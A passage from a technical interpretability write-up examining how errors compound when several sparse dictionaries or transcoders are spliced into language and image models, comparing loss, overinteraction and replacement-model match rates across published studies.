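Neighbouring errors may be correlated. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the three components, and it linearly predicts about half of the dictionary's error. The components' reconstructions would predict at most 30% of the error, even if their shares added up in full. Much of the remaining predictive information is therefore probably in the components' own reconstruction errors. This inference is not certain, because the attention dictionary is applied before a normalisation step that a linear map can't reproduce. Regressing the layer-20 error directly on the layer-19 errors would settle whether they are correlated,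 and would require only public dictionaries.

The *sizes* of errors are probably correlated across layers too. Engels and colleagues could predict 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length from the activation, and wider dictionaries tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as narrower ones at the same layer. Since activations at nearby layers are also similar, a token that is hard to reconstruct at one layer is probably hard at the next. This correlation wouldn't change the average squared deviation if the errors still pointed in unrelated directions, but it would concentrate the damage on certain tokens, where the combined error may be too large for small-error approximations to hold.

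Any such correlations should weaken with distance between layers. Poduval and colleagues found that a linear map from one layer's activation in Gemma 2 9B predicts a large share of a later layer's variance, but the share falls as the layers get further apart. Widely spaced dictionaries are therefore less likely to miss the same content, though an error also passes through more blocks, where it can grow or fade, before it reaches the next dictionary.

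## How much loss do several dictionaries cause together?

In February 2024, a reader of *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* asked Bloom what would happen with all twelve dictionaries spliced in at once. The worst of them raised the loss by about 0.3 nats on its own, which the reader recalled as roughly the difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. The reader expected the errors to add up, "possibly even worse than linearly", unless every dictionary missed the same content and later layers did not use it. Bloom had not tried more than one dictionary at a time, but had once or twice seen errors from an early dictionary spread to later layers.

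The twelve delta losses in Bloom's table sum to 1.67 nats. If the losses simply added up, splicing in all twelve dictionaries together would raise GPT-2 small's loss from 3.3 nats to about 5.0. The rounding error in Bloom's baseline enters the sum twelve times, so the total could be off by up to 0.6 nats.

The sum also assumes that each dictionary works as well in the stack as it does alone. Another reader tested two of the dictionaries on longer passages and got a loss of 6.45 nats at layer 1, compared with Bloom's 3.33, and 4.38 at layer 7, compared with Bloom's 3.45. The figures agreed once the reader limited passages to 128 tokens, the length Bloom had used in training. A dictionary that adds little loss on familiar inputs can therefore add much more on unfamiliar ones, and in a stack every dictionary after the first receives activations it was not trained on.

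### Up to fifteen dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced up to fifteen of the Llama Scope dictionaries into the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. For each number of dictionaries, they chose layers that were as far apart as possible. They measured the compound loss, which is the model's total loss with all the dictionaries in place, before and after training a small change to the model's weights to help it work with the dictionaries.

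| Dictionaries | Layers | Compound loss | Compound loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, … 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3, 6, 9, … 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 2, 4, 6, … 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$ nats. With fifteen dictionaries and no adaptation, Llama does only slightly better, typically giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 60,000 instead of 1 in 128,000. Five dictionaries are enough to make it worse than a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

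A splice nearly always raises the loss, so the unmodified model's loss is almost certainly below the 2.60 nats measured with one dictionary. Five dictionaries therefore add at least 7.3 nats, and seven add at least 5.2.

### Why did five dictionaries do worse than seven?

The sets of five and seven share only layers 12 and 24. The set of five also includes layers 6, 18 and 30, so one of those dictionaries may be unusually harmful. Layer 30 is unlikely to be the cause, because the set of three includes it and has a loss of only 3.55 nats. The remaining candidates, layers 6 and 18, are both also in the sets of ten and fifteen, which are the only other sets with a loss above 9 nats.

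The set of ten adds dictionaries at layers 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 to the smaller set of five, which raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. A dictionary at layer 6 or 18 may have already destroyed most of what the model could use. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the set of seven avoids both layers and still adds more than 5 nats.

The spacing between dictionaries doesn't explain the order either. A wider gap gives an error more blocks in which to grow, which could make the set of five worse than the set of seven. But the set of three has the widest gaps and adds little loss, and the set of ten causes the same loss as the set of five even though its gaps are half as wide.

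The larger sets also start earlier in the model, which is another problem with the comparison. From the smallest set to the largest, the first dictionary is at layer 16, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Loss rises as the first dictionary gets earlier, except for the reversal between five and seven dictionaries, so part of the increase could come from splicing at early layers rather than from the number of dictionaries.

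Massive activations are one possible reason that splicing in a dictionary greatly increases loss. If a residual-stream dictionary reconstructs them badly at the first token, the model is unlikely to recover the missing signal, because that token can attend only to itself.

Massive activations also impair reconstruction of other tokens. When Delisle and Tan let the dominant direction bypass the dictionary, about 84% of the reduction in GPT-2's remaining error came from ordinary tokens. The bypass acts as an extra latent, but most of the improvement remained when the dictionaries had one latent fewer to compensate. They kept 68–80% of it in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan didn't test stacks, so it is a guess that the same thing happens at layers 6 and 18 of Llama.

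One could easily check whether the added loss comes mainly from the layer 6 dictionary or from the combination by splicing in each of the five dictionaries alone, then each set of four. If layer 6 is the main source, the loss should fall sharply only when its dictionary is left out. If the loss falls moderately whichever dictionary is left out, it comes from the combination.

### Adapting the model to its dictionaries

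The low-rank adaptation that Chen and colleagues used, often called LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, so the correction has far fewer parameters than $W$. The dictionaries do not change.

Adaptation reduced the compound loss of five dictionaries from 9.88 to 2.94 nats. With three dictionaries, the adapted model's loss was 2.45 nats, lower than the original model's loss with one dictionary. The set of five was still slightly worse than the set of seven, but the difference shrank from 2.05 to 0.16 nats.

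Most of the damage in the unadapted stack of five dictionaries probably comes from a mismatch, in which the model's weights respond badly to reconstructions and the dictionaries respond badly to the resulting activations. A small change to the weights could not restore essential information discarded by the sparse codes, yet an adapted Llama predicts text fairly well with all five dictionaries in place. With fifteen dictionaries, adaptation still removed 5.2 nats but left a loss of 5.78, so more of the damage there may come from information that the dictionaries discard. A larger correction or longer training might also have reduced the loss further.

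However, adaptation changes the model. The adapted model may have learned to produce activations that the dictionaries reconstruct well, and a low compound loss would then be weaker evidence that the dictionaries describe the original Llama well.

Chen and colleagues took their measure from *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* (Lai and Heimersheim, 2024). Lai and Heimersheim trained a four-layer transformer with 64 dimensions to predict Shakespeare character by character, with a dictionary before and after every block, five in all. To make the model suit its dictionaries, they added the dictionaries' reconstruction and sparsity losses to the model's own loss from the start of training. They divided each reconstruction loss by the length of the activations because the model could otherwise have reduced the penalty just by shrinking them.

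After training, they discarded those dictionaries and trained new ones, both on this model and on an ordinary one, to check that the model itself had changed. They repeated this for ten pairs of models. To test whole stacks, they replaced the residual stream at all five places and plotted the "compound cross-entropy loss increase" against the total number of active latents across layers. The specially trained models gave better results overall. Individual layers mostly improved too, though layer 3 did so less reliably.

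Lai and Heimersheim measure the increase in loss over the unmodified model, while Chen and colleagues report the total loss, so their figures can't be compared directly. The toy model also overfitted its small dataset. The dictionary penalty may have reduced this overfitting, since the specially trained models predicted text slightly better even without dictionaries. Lai and Heimersheim doubt that the method will become popular for large models, because it requires training the model and its dictionaries at the same time.

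Others keep the model fixed and train the dictionaries to work together. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, for example, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer.

### Dictionaries that encode only what is new

Poduval and colleagues' residualized autoencoders also leave the model unchanged. Much of what the residual stream contains at one layer was already there a few layers earlier. Ordinary dictionaries trained separately on the two layers must each learn this shared content, whereas a residualized dictionary encodes only the part of the later layer that a linear map from the earlier layer can't predict.

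For each neighbouring pair of selected layers, Poduval and colleagues fitted the map's matrix $A_k$ and constant vector $c_k$ to clean activations on 500,000 tokens. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Subtracting the prediction from the later activation leaves the remainder

$$r_{k+1} = x_{k+1} - (A_k x_k + c_k)$$

Remainders differ in size across layers, so they were rescaled to a common size before a separate dictionary was trained on each. Every dictionary had 65,536 latents. The first selected layer had no predecessor, so its dictionary encoded the activation minus its mean.

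To reconstruct a full activation, one starts at the first layer and works forward. If $\hat r_{k+1}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the remainder, scaled back to its original size, then

$$\hat x_{k+1} = A_k \hat x_k + c_k + \hat r_{k+1}$$

In a sequential run, the dictionary at the later layer subtracts the prediction made from the previous *reconstruction*.

A one-dimensional example shows the benefit. Suppose the clean activation is 10 at the first layer and 11.5 at the second, and the fitted map multiplies by 1.1. The map predicts 11, so the second dictionary is trained to encode the remainder of 0.5. Now suppose the first dictionary outputs 9 instead of 10, and the blocks in between turn this into 10.4. An ordinary dictionary at the second layer would receive 10.4, although it was trained on 11.5. The residualized one receives $10.4 - 1.1 \times 9 = 0.5$, the same as in training.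 However, the stream is still 1.1 too low after the second dictionary.

Poduval and colleagues tested three sets of layers between layers 2 and 26 of Gemma 2 9B. The layers were four, six or eight apart, giving seven, five or four dictionaries, each with 160 active latents per token. With sequential replacement, ordinary dictionaries raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats and residualized ones by 0.74 to 1.09, roughly half as much. Even the smallest increase, 0.74 nats, cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about half, and the largest, 2.37 nats, cuts it by about 90%.

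Some of the residualized dictionaries' advantage could come from using more active latents. An ordinary dictionary at the last selected layer rebuilds the whole stream from 160 active latents. The residualized reconstruction there also includes everything carried forward from earlier dictionaries, so in the set of seven it can use up to 1,120. An ordinary stack with more active latents at its later layers would be a fairer baseline.

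Poduval and colleagues placed dictionaries at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, each with an L0 of 40, 80, 160 or 320 active latents. With teacher forcing, residualized dictionaries did best at every L0, and at 320 they gave a loss of 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model. With sequential replacement, ordinary dictionaries did better at an L0 of 40, and residualized ones did better only at 160 and 320.

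Poduval and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code misses too much of the remainder, and the linear maps can't recover what the dictionary doesn't encode. Another possible reason is that an ordinary dictionary may filter out some of the earlier error, whereas a residualized one adds the carried-forward prediction back unfiltered. Filtering would help most when errors are large, as they are at low L0.

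Residualized dictionaries had latents that were less redundant than those of ordinary dictionaries, and they did better when a simple classifier read a concept from a few latents. But ordinary dictionaries were usually better in a Pythia test of removing a misleading attribute from the model's representation without harming the useful information. Residualization also needs a full matrix for each pair of layers, which could require a lot of computing resources in wider models or with many selected layers.

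### Is the joint loss larger than the sum of its parts?

The forum question was whether errors from several dictionaries add up, or do something worse. Poduval and colleagues measure this with overinteraction. For a set of layers $S$,

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the delta loss with all the dictionaries in place, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ is the delta loss with only the dictionary at layer $\ell$. Suppose three dictionaries raise the loss by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 nats on their own, which adds up to 1.0. If together they raise it by 1.6, the overinteraction is +0.6. If they raise it by 0.7, it is −0.3.

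When errors are small, one can see what makes it positive or negative. Take two residual-stream dictionaries. Let $a$ be the first one's error by the time it reaches the second, $e$ the second one's error on clean input, and $\tilde e$ its error on the input that the first has altered. Using the same curvature $H$ as before, and leaving out the gradient term,

$$\mathrm{OI} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[a^{\top} H \tilde e\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde e^{\top} H \tilde e\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\top} H e\right]\right)$$

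The first term is positive when the two errors point the same way in directions that affect the loss, for instance because both dictionaries shorten the residual stream vector, and negative when the second dictionary removes some of the first one's error. The second term is positive when altered inputs make the second dictionary worse, and negative when the first dictionary has already dropped content that the second would have dropped.

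For ordinary dictionaries in Pythia-1.4B, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially at low L0. The four dictionaries together raised the loss by much less than the sum of their separate delta losses. For residualized dictionaries, overinteraction was much closer to zero at an L0 of 80 or more.

A strongly negative overinteraction means that some of the ordinary dictionaries do serious damage on their own, not that the stack works well. The joint delta loss is normally above zero, so overinteraction can't fall below minus the sum of the single losses, and it can be strongly negative only if those losses are large.

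One explanation is a ceiling on the loss. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, 8.6 above the unmodified model. The loss can go higher if a model becomes confidently wrong, as Gemma-7B did without its last MLP. But when a model's activations carry less and less information about the text, its loss tends to level off before it gets that high. Two dictionaries that each raise the loss by 6 nats alone are therefore unlikely to raise it by 12 together.

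The ceiling also applies to each token separately. One participant in the discussion of Bloom's dictionaries had seen a long tail of badly affected examples when splicing a dictionary into one layer of GPT-2 small. If dictionaries at different layers all ruin the predictions for the same tokens, splicing them in together can't raise the loss on those tokens much further, even when the average loss is far below that of uniform guessing.

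The second explanation is that the dictionaries damage the same content. If several dictionaries miss the same content, the first one removes it and the others have nothing left to remove. The residualized results fit this explanation, because those dictionaries are trained not to repeat what an earlier layer already contains. But the results don't prove it, because residualized dictionaries may also do less damage on their own. If so, their losses would be further from the ceiling, which would also move overinteraction towards zero.

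A single dictionary that greatly raises the loss can't explain the result by itself. Suppose one dictionary raises the loss by 3 nats alone and three others raise it by 0.2 each, for a sum of 3.6. Unless the others offset some of the loss from the first, the joint delta loss should be about 3 or higher, so overinteraction could be no lower than about −0.6. But several dictionaries that each greatly raise the loss through the same fault could produce a large negative value. If all four failed to reproduce the massive activation at the first token, and that failure raised the loss by 1.2 nats no matter how many dictionaries shared it, the sum would be 4.8, the joint delta loss 1.2, and overinteraction −3.6.

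The ceiling and some form of shared damage are thus the more plausible explanations, and both could be true. Dividing overinteraction by the sum of the single losses and comparing the ratio across L0 values could help separate them. If the ceiling is the cause, the ratio should approach zero as L0 increases, because a ceiling stops mattering once the losses are small. If the dictionaries keep missing the same content at every L0, the ratio should stay roughly constant.

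### What "compounding" can mean

Researchers often say that the errors of several dictionaries compound, but this can mean different things. It can mean that the deviation in the activations grows as it passes through later blocks, that later dictionaries make larger errors because they receive altered inputs, or that the joint loss is larger than the sum of the losses each dictionary causes alone. The first two can happen without the joint loss exceeding that sum.

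To see how, suppose three residual-stream dictionaries each introduce the same relative squared error, the blocks between them multiply the squared error by 1.5, and the errors are uncorrelated. Let $q$ be the relative squared error after the last dictionary, and suppose the loss follows an invented curve that rises steadily at first and levels off at 9 nats:

$$\Delta = 9\,(1 - e^{-q})$$

If each dictionary adds an error of 0.5, $q$ after the third one is $0.5 \times (1.5^2 + 1.5 + 1) = 2.375$. With only the first dictionary in place, $q$ at the same point is $0.5 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$.

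| Error from each dictionary | Delta losses alone | Sum | Joint delta loss | Overinteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.08, 4.75, 3.54 | 14.37 | 8.16 | −6.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.20, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.01 |

The errors grow at the same rate in both rows, but overinteraction is strongly negative in one and almost zero in the other. Its sign is therefore little evidence of whether errors grow inside the model. In this example, the single losses already include that growth, because an early dictionary's error grows on the way to the output whether or not other dictionaries are in place.

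The residualized dictionaries in Gemma 2 9B raised the loss at least twelve times as much with sequential replacement as with teacher forcing, which is more direct evidence that later dictionaries do worse on altered inputs.

The Llama results don't show whether the joint loss is above or below the sum of the individual losses, because they include only one single-dictionary loss for comparison. If the losses were additive, the five dictionaries in the set would have to add at least 1.5 nats each on average. That seems too high for a typical dictionary in the set, given that the wider Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15 has a delta loss of only 0.162 nats. Either the joint loss is well above the sum, or a few of the dictionaries are far worse than the one at layer 15.

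The loss in Llama shows some sign of a ceiling. Going from the single dictionary at layer 16 to the set of seven, which includes it, adds 0.87 nats per extra dictionary. Going from those seven to the set of fifteen, which includes all of them, adds only 0.40 nats per extra dictionary. The extra dictionaries are at different layers, so this isn't a clean test, but a slowdown like this is expected as the loss approaches that of uniform guessing.

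### Why does Llama lose so much more than Gemma?

Seven ordinary dictionaries together add at least 5.2 nats of loss in Llama, while the largest increase among the three sets in Gemma is 2.37 nats. The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect this comparison.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token at each layer | 50 | 160 |
| Layers in the set of seven | 4 to 28 | 2 to 26 |
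| Blocks after the last splice | 3 | 15 |
| Added loss | At least 5.2 nats | 1.59 to 2.37 nats across all three sets |

L0 is probably the most important difference, and it alone could account for most of the gap. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a residual dictionary with an L0 of 29 had about 3.3 times the delta loss of one with an L0 of 123. If lowering L0 from 160 to 50 had a similar effect on a whole stack in Gemma 2 9B, its 1.6 to 2.4 nats would become about 5 to 8, close to the increases in Llama. This estimate is rough because it uses a ratio from one layer of another model and ignores any interaction between dictionaries.

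Depth probably contributes as well. Gemma 2 9B has 42 blocks, and Poduval and colleagues stopped at layer 26, well before the last layers, where residual-stream dictionaries tend to add the most loss. The Llama sets with more than one dictionary all extend to layer 28 or 30 out of 32. But all three Gemma sets begin at layer 2, as early as the set of fifteen in Llama, so an early first dictionary is not enough to cause severe loss, at least at an L0 of 160.

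The dictionaries also come from different training runs, and the two models may depend on massive activations to different extents. To help separate these causes, one could splice seven public Gemma Scope dictionaries into Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 50, first at layers 2 to 26 and then at evenly spaced layers reaching almost to the end of the model. If low L0 is the main cause, the first stack should already add several nats of loss. Most of the extra loss should appear only with the second stack if late layers matter more.

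## How well does a model run when every MLP is replaced?

Models run rather poorly with every MLP replaced. In the best-known test, a small language model with transcoders replacing all its MLPs chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of fairly hard prompts. The much higher figure for Qwen3-0.6B, close to 99%, probably comes from a model with error corrections, so it isn't comparable. Reconstruction error is only a rough guide to these results. Pruned neurons can reconstruct MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders, yet keep the model's predictions closer to the original.

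### Building a full replacement model

A full replacement model has transcoders in place of all its MLPs and no error correction. The embedding, attention sublayers, normalisation steps and output matrix stay as they were. The transcoders can be per-layer, with a separate one for each MLP, or cross-layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mainly used the cross-layer kind. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ would read, the latents there and the estimate of that MLP's output are

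$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. In both cases, each block of the replacement model runs as follows:

1. The attention sublayer reads the current stream, computes its attention pattern as usual and adds its output.
2. The encoder for that layer reads the result and computes the latents.
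3. The estimate $\hat y^\ell$ goes into the stream in place of the MLP's output.

In a full replacement model, attention runs as usual, so an error in an early MLP output can change which tokens later heads attend to. Researchers trace circuits with local replacement models, which avoid this by freezing the attention patterns at their original values. These models also add back whatever each transcoder missed, so they reproduce the original output however bad the transcoders are. Testing whether the transcoders can replace the MLPs without these corrections requires a full replacement model.

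Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on activations from the unmodified model, but in the full replacement model only the first transcoder still receives such activations. Let $M$ be an MLP, $T$ its transcoder, $x$ the clean input and $\delta$ the deviation that earlier errors have caused. For small deviations,

$$T(x+\delta) - M(x+\delta) \approx \big[T(x) - M(x)\big] + (J_T - J_M)\,\delta$$

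$J_T$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how each output responds to a small change in the input. Training directly reduces the first term, the error on clean inputs, but affects the second only indirectly, through the variety of clean inputs in the training data. A transcoder can therefore have a low FVU and still respond to earlier errors quite differently from the MLP it replaces.

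An obvious remedy is to train all the transcoders together inside the replacement model. One risk is that a transcoder could learn to compensate for errors from earlier transcoders, which the original MLP never had to do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studied a four-layer model and included transcoders trained with and without these earlier errors. It found that methods trained end to end, to match the model's final predictions, were less robust than its own method when the test procedure differed from the training procedure.

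### The 50% match

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs in 18L, an 18-layer research model whose first layer has no MLP. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for 18L has 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. After the replacement, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

The prompts were short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. To filter out "boring" tokens, the team kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Since the original model is right on all of these prompts, the replacement model is right on half of them.

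This selection makes it hard to estimate the match rate on ordinary text. Leaving out confident predictions probably lowers the measured rate, because only a large error would change those predictions. Leaving out the original model's mistakes probably raises it, because the model is often unsure when it is wrong, and a small error can then change which token ranks first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the result as a match on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which could suggest that the team chose the prompts at random.

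*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small with a cross-layer transcoder that has 589,824 latents and an L0 of 79 and was trained on 100 million tokens. Goodfire considers this consistent with the result for 18L. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the GPT-2 transcoder is better, since the model is different and the test tokens may have been easier.

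Top-token agreement is also a coarse measure. A replacement could cut the correct token's probability from 70% to 40% and still agree with the original, or cut it from 35% to 30% and disagree. KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account and is closely related to delta loss. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the original and replacement models, and $p$ is correct for the text, the average increase in loss at a given position is

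$$\sum_y p_y \ln \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

which is the KL divergence. The average KL divergence is therefore a reasonable estimate of delta loss when the model is well calibrated.

*Circuit Tracing* also tested per-layer transcoders and the model's own neurons, with activations below a threshold set to zero. Cross-layer transcoders had the highest match rate, which rose with the number of latents. Both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed the neurons on reconstruction and also had lower KL divergence.

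*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) studied a version of Pythia-410M that predicts cell types from gene data written as text. Replacing every MLP with a per-layer transcoder raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67. The transcoders' delta loss of 2.15 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost 90%.

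The same result is 79% when measured as loss recovered. This figure makes the result look better than it is, because the baseline is the model with its MLPs removed, which does worse than a uniform guess. The transcoders had only 8,192 latents each, and the text was unusual. Larger transcoders on ordinary text might do considerably better.

### Do cross-layer transcoders run better than per-layer ones?

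In 18L, cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones when both kinds have the same total number of latents. But each cross-layer latent needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. With 17 layers, a latent writes to nine on average, so the cross-layer version has about nine times as many decoder parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders were better on some measures and about equal on others.

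Cross-layer transcoders may have a particular advantage when every MLP is replaced. The latents at the first replaced layer read a clean stream, so they have the same values as in an unmodified run. A cross-layer transcoder can use them to write part of every later MLP output, and errors in between can't affect that part. A per-layer transcoder at a later layer has to compute its MLP's whole output from the altered stream. The benefit shrinks with depth, since the latents at later layers read altered activations in either design.

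Cross-layer transcoders also need fewer steps to keep information in the residual stream. In many models, including 18L, the stream's norm grows roughly exponentially with depth, so information from earlier layers becomes relatively smaller unless something keeps amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a suitable latent at each layer to amplify it, and one missing latent can interrupt the process. A single cross-layer latent can supply all the later amplification.

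In vision transformers, however, cross-layer transcoders show no clear advantage over per-layer ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* trained both kinds with the same sparsity on a 12-layer image model. The cross-layer transcoders matched or slightly outperformed the per-layer ones when they replaced the MLPs only for the class token, and the two were about equal when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens.

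One would expect roughly this if most of the damage starts in the early layers, where a cross-layer transcoder has few earlier latents to use. Classification accuracy may also be too coarse to show a small difference, since an image classifier only has to rank the right category first, while a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

### Pruned neurons as replacements

Neurons did much worse than transcoders in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, but a small correction can reverse the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a different method of choosing neurons in Gemma 3 4B. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ has the activation

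$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two linear functions of the input. The sign of $a_i$ depends mainly on $u_i$, and a strongly active neuron responds to a different input direction for each sign. They therefore treated each neuron as two features, one positive and one negative, and kept only the $k$ most active ones on each token. They recommend a $k$ of about 50 to 64. The MLP's own output matrix turns these activations into a vector $y$, and a learned linear map then corrects it:

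$$\hat y = W_{recon}\,y + b$$

The map starts as the identity, so training begins from the uncorrected neurons. With this correction, the neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU.

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the very high FVU of the uncorrected neurons to the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. Suppose pruning leaves an output with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the original. Normalisation restores it to full length, so if both vectors have length 1, the squared error is $2 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. Shrinking the output to its best length would reduce the error to $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. A learned map can easily rescale the output in this way and also change its direction.

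The neurons' advantage in KL divergence also appeared in the other models tested. Across these models, transcoders had a lower FVU than neurons with the plain correction but a higher FVU than neurons with an added skip connection. Transcoders had substantially higher KL divergence than both kinds of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the correction was trained on KL divergence and the transcoders were not, which could explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would give transcoders the same linear map and training. If the neurons still did better, the case against transcoders would be much stronger.

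Neurons have another advantage that doesn't depend on the objective. They keep the original MLP's input weights, so even when earlier errors alter the stream, each neuron computes the same activation from it as the original MLP would. A transcoder's encoder has learned to imitate the MLP only on clean inputs.

The Jacobians give some evidence for this explanation. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Even with the best possible scaling, the transcoder would therefore reproduce only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the squared change in the MLP's output after a small deviation in a random direction. Across late layers, pruned neurons with no correction matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as transcoders did, or better.

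The real figure may be higher, because errors inside a replacement model don't point in random directions. They are probably larger along directions in which the clean activations vary, and the transcoder has had more chance to learn how the MLP responds along those directions. Still, a weak match between the Jacobians is a plausible reason why a stack of transcoders would do worse than their individual FVUs suggest.

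Reconstruction error is therefore most useful for comparing transcoders of the same kind. In 18L, larger cross-layer transcoders had both lower reconstruction error and a higher match rate. FVU on clean inputs is less useful for comparing different kinds of replacement, because it doesn't measure whether the errors affect later layers or how the replacement responds to inputs altered by earlier errors. Researchers could measure that response by feeding the altered stream to both the transcoder and the original MLP at each layer, then comparing their outputs. An error much larger than the one on clean inputs would mean that earlier errors make the transcoder much less accurate.

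### Replacing 32 MLPs in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from random noise in four denoising steps. The first part of the model has 19 blocks, each with one MLP for the image and another for the text prompt. The team trained 32 per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP in the first 16 of these blocks. Because the MLPs' inputs change as the noise is removed, each transcoder also receives the current step as an input.

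They then replaced all 32 MLPs at every step, keeping the original attention and normalisation and adding no error terms. For 512 prompts, they compared the model's final output with the original's before decoding it into an image. The mean cosine similarity was 0.784 and the mean squared error was 0.479. If the two outputs have about the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.784 means that the squared length of their difference is $2(1 - 0.784) = 43\%$ of the squared length of either.

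In the sample images, the replacement model kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues consider this faithful enough for circuit analysis. Whether it is faithful enough is hard to judge from the cosine similarity alone, because two images generated from the same starting noise might be fairly similar even with different prompts. Measuring that similarity would give a useful baseline, and checking how well each image matches its prompt would also help.

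The image MLPs were much harder to replace than the text ones. Their transcoders had normalised errors of 0.04 to 0.30, compared with 0.001 to 0.011 for text. Replacing only the text MLPs and then only the image MLPs would show whether the image transcoders also cause most of the final difference.

Some of the difference may come from the generation process, which can amplify tiny errors. The team also tested an error-corrected model that should reproduce the original exactly, apart from rounding. Using it only at the first step, which leaves three more steps for errors to grow, reduced the cosine similarity of the final output to 0.985. Using it only at the last step left the similarity at 1.000 to four decimal places.

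However, the last three of the 19 blocks kept their original MLPs, as did the 38 blocks of a different design that follow them. These later blocks may have compensated for some of the error the replacements introduced, so the result doesn't show how FLUX would perform with every MLP replaced.

### The near-99% match for Qwen3

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report far better agreement for Qwen3 in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They study how a language model extracts facts about a user from a conversation, decides whether to update its store of those facts, and answers questions from the store. For each model size, they compared the replacement model's next token with the original's on 50 prompts for each operation.

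| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Same top token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-14B | Low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% is 148 matches and 97.3% is 146. In describing this test, Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the replacement model included error terms. But for circuit tracing, they define a replacement model with an error term for every MLP and frozen attention patterns. If they used that model here, it should reproduce the original model exactly, and the few mismatches would come from rounding.

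The numbers fit this explanation well. A KL divergence of 0.0004 nats corresponds to a delta loss of about the same size. In the earlier results for Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, replacing a *single* MLP output with its reconstruction raised the loss by at least 0.008 nats, about 20 times as much. It would be surprising if replacing all 28 MLPs of Qwen3-0.6B with no correction raised it by so much less. Transcoders with a low L0 should also make larger errors, yet the models that use them match the original at least as often as the others do, which makes sense if error terms are in place, because L0 would then make no difference.

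Easy prompts could explain some of the agreement. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, and in one of the three operations the model has only four options, so its predictions may be very confident. Small errors would then rarely change the top token, and the KL divergence could also be lower than on ordinary text, so the case for error terms is strong but not conclusive.

Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuits for extracting or retrieving facts in the 0.6B model, and they use the 98.7% match to rule out poor transcoders as the cause. If the replacement model included error terms, the match can't rule this out, because even a useless transcoder would score close to 100%. Running the same prompts without error terms and with attention recomputed would settle the question and give a fairer comparison with the 50% for 18L.

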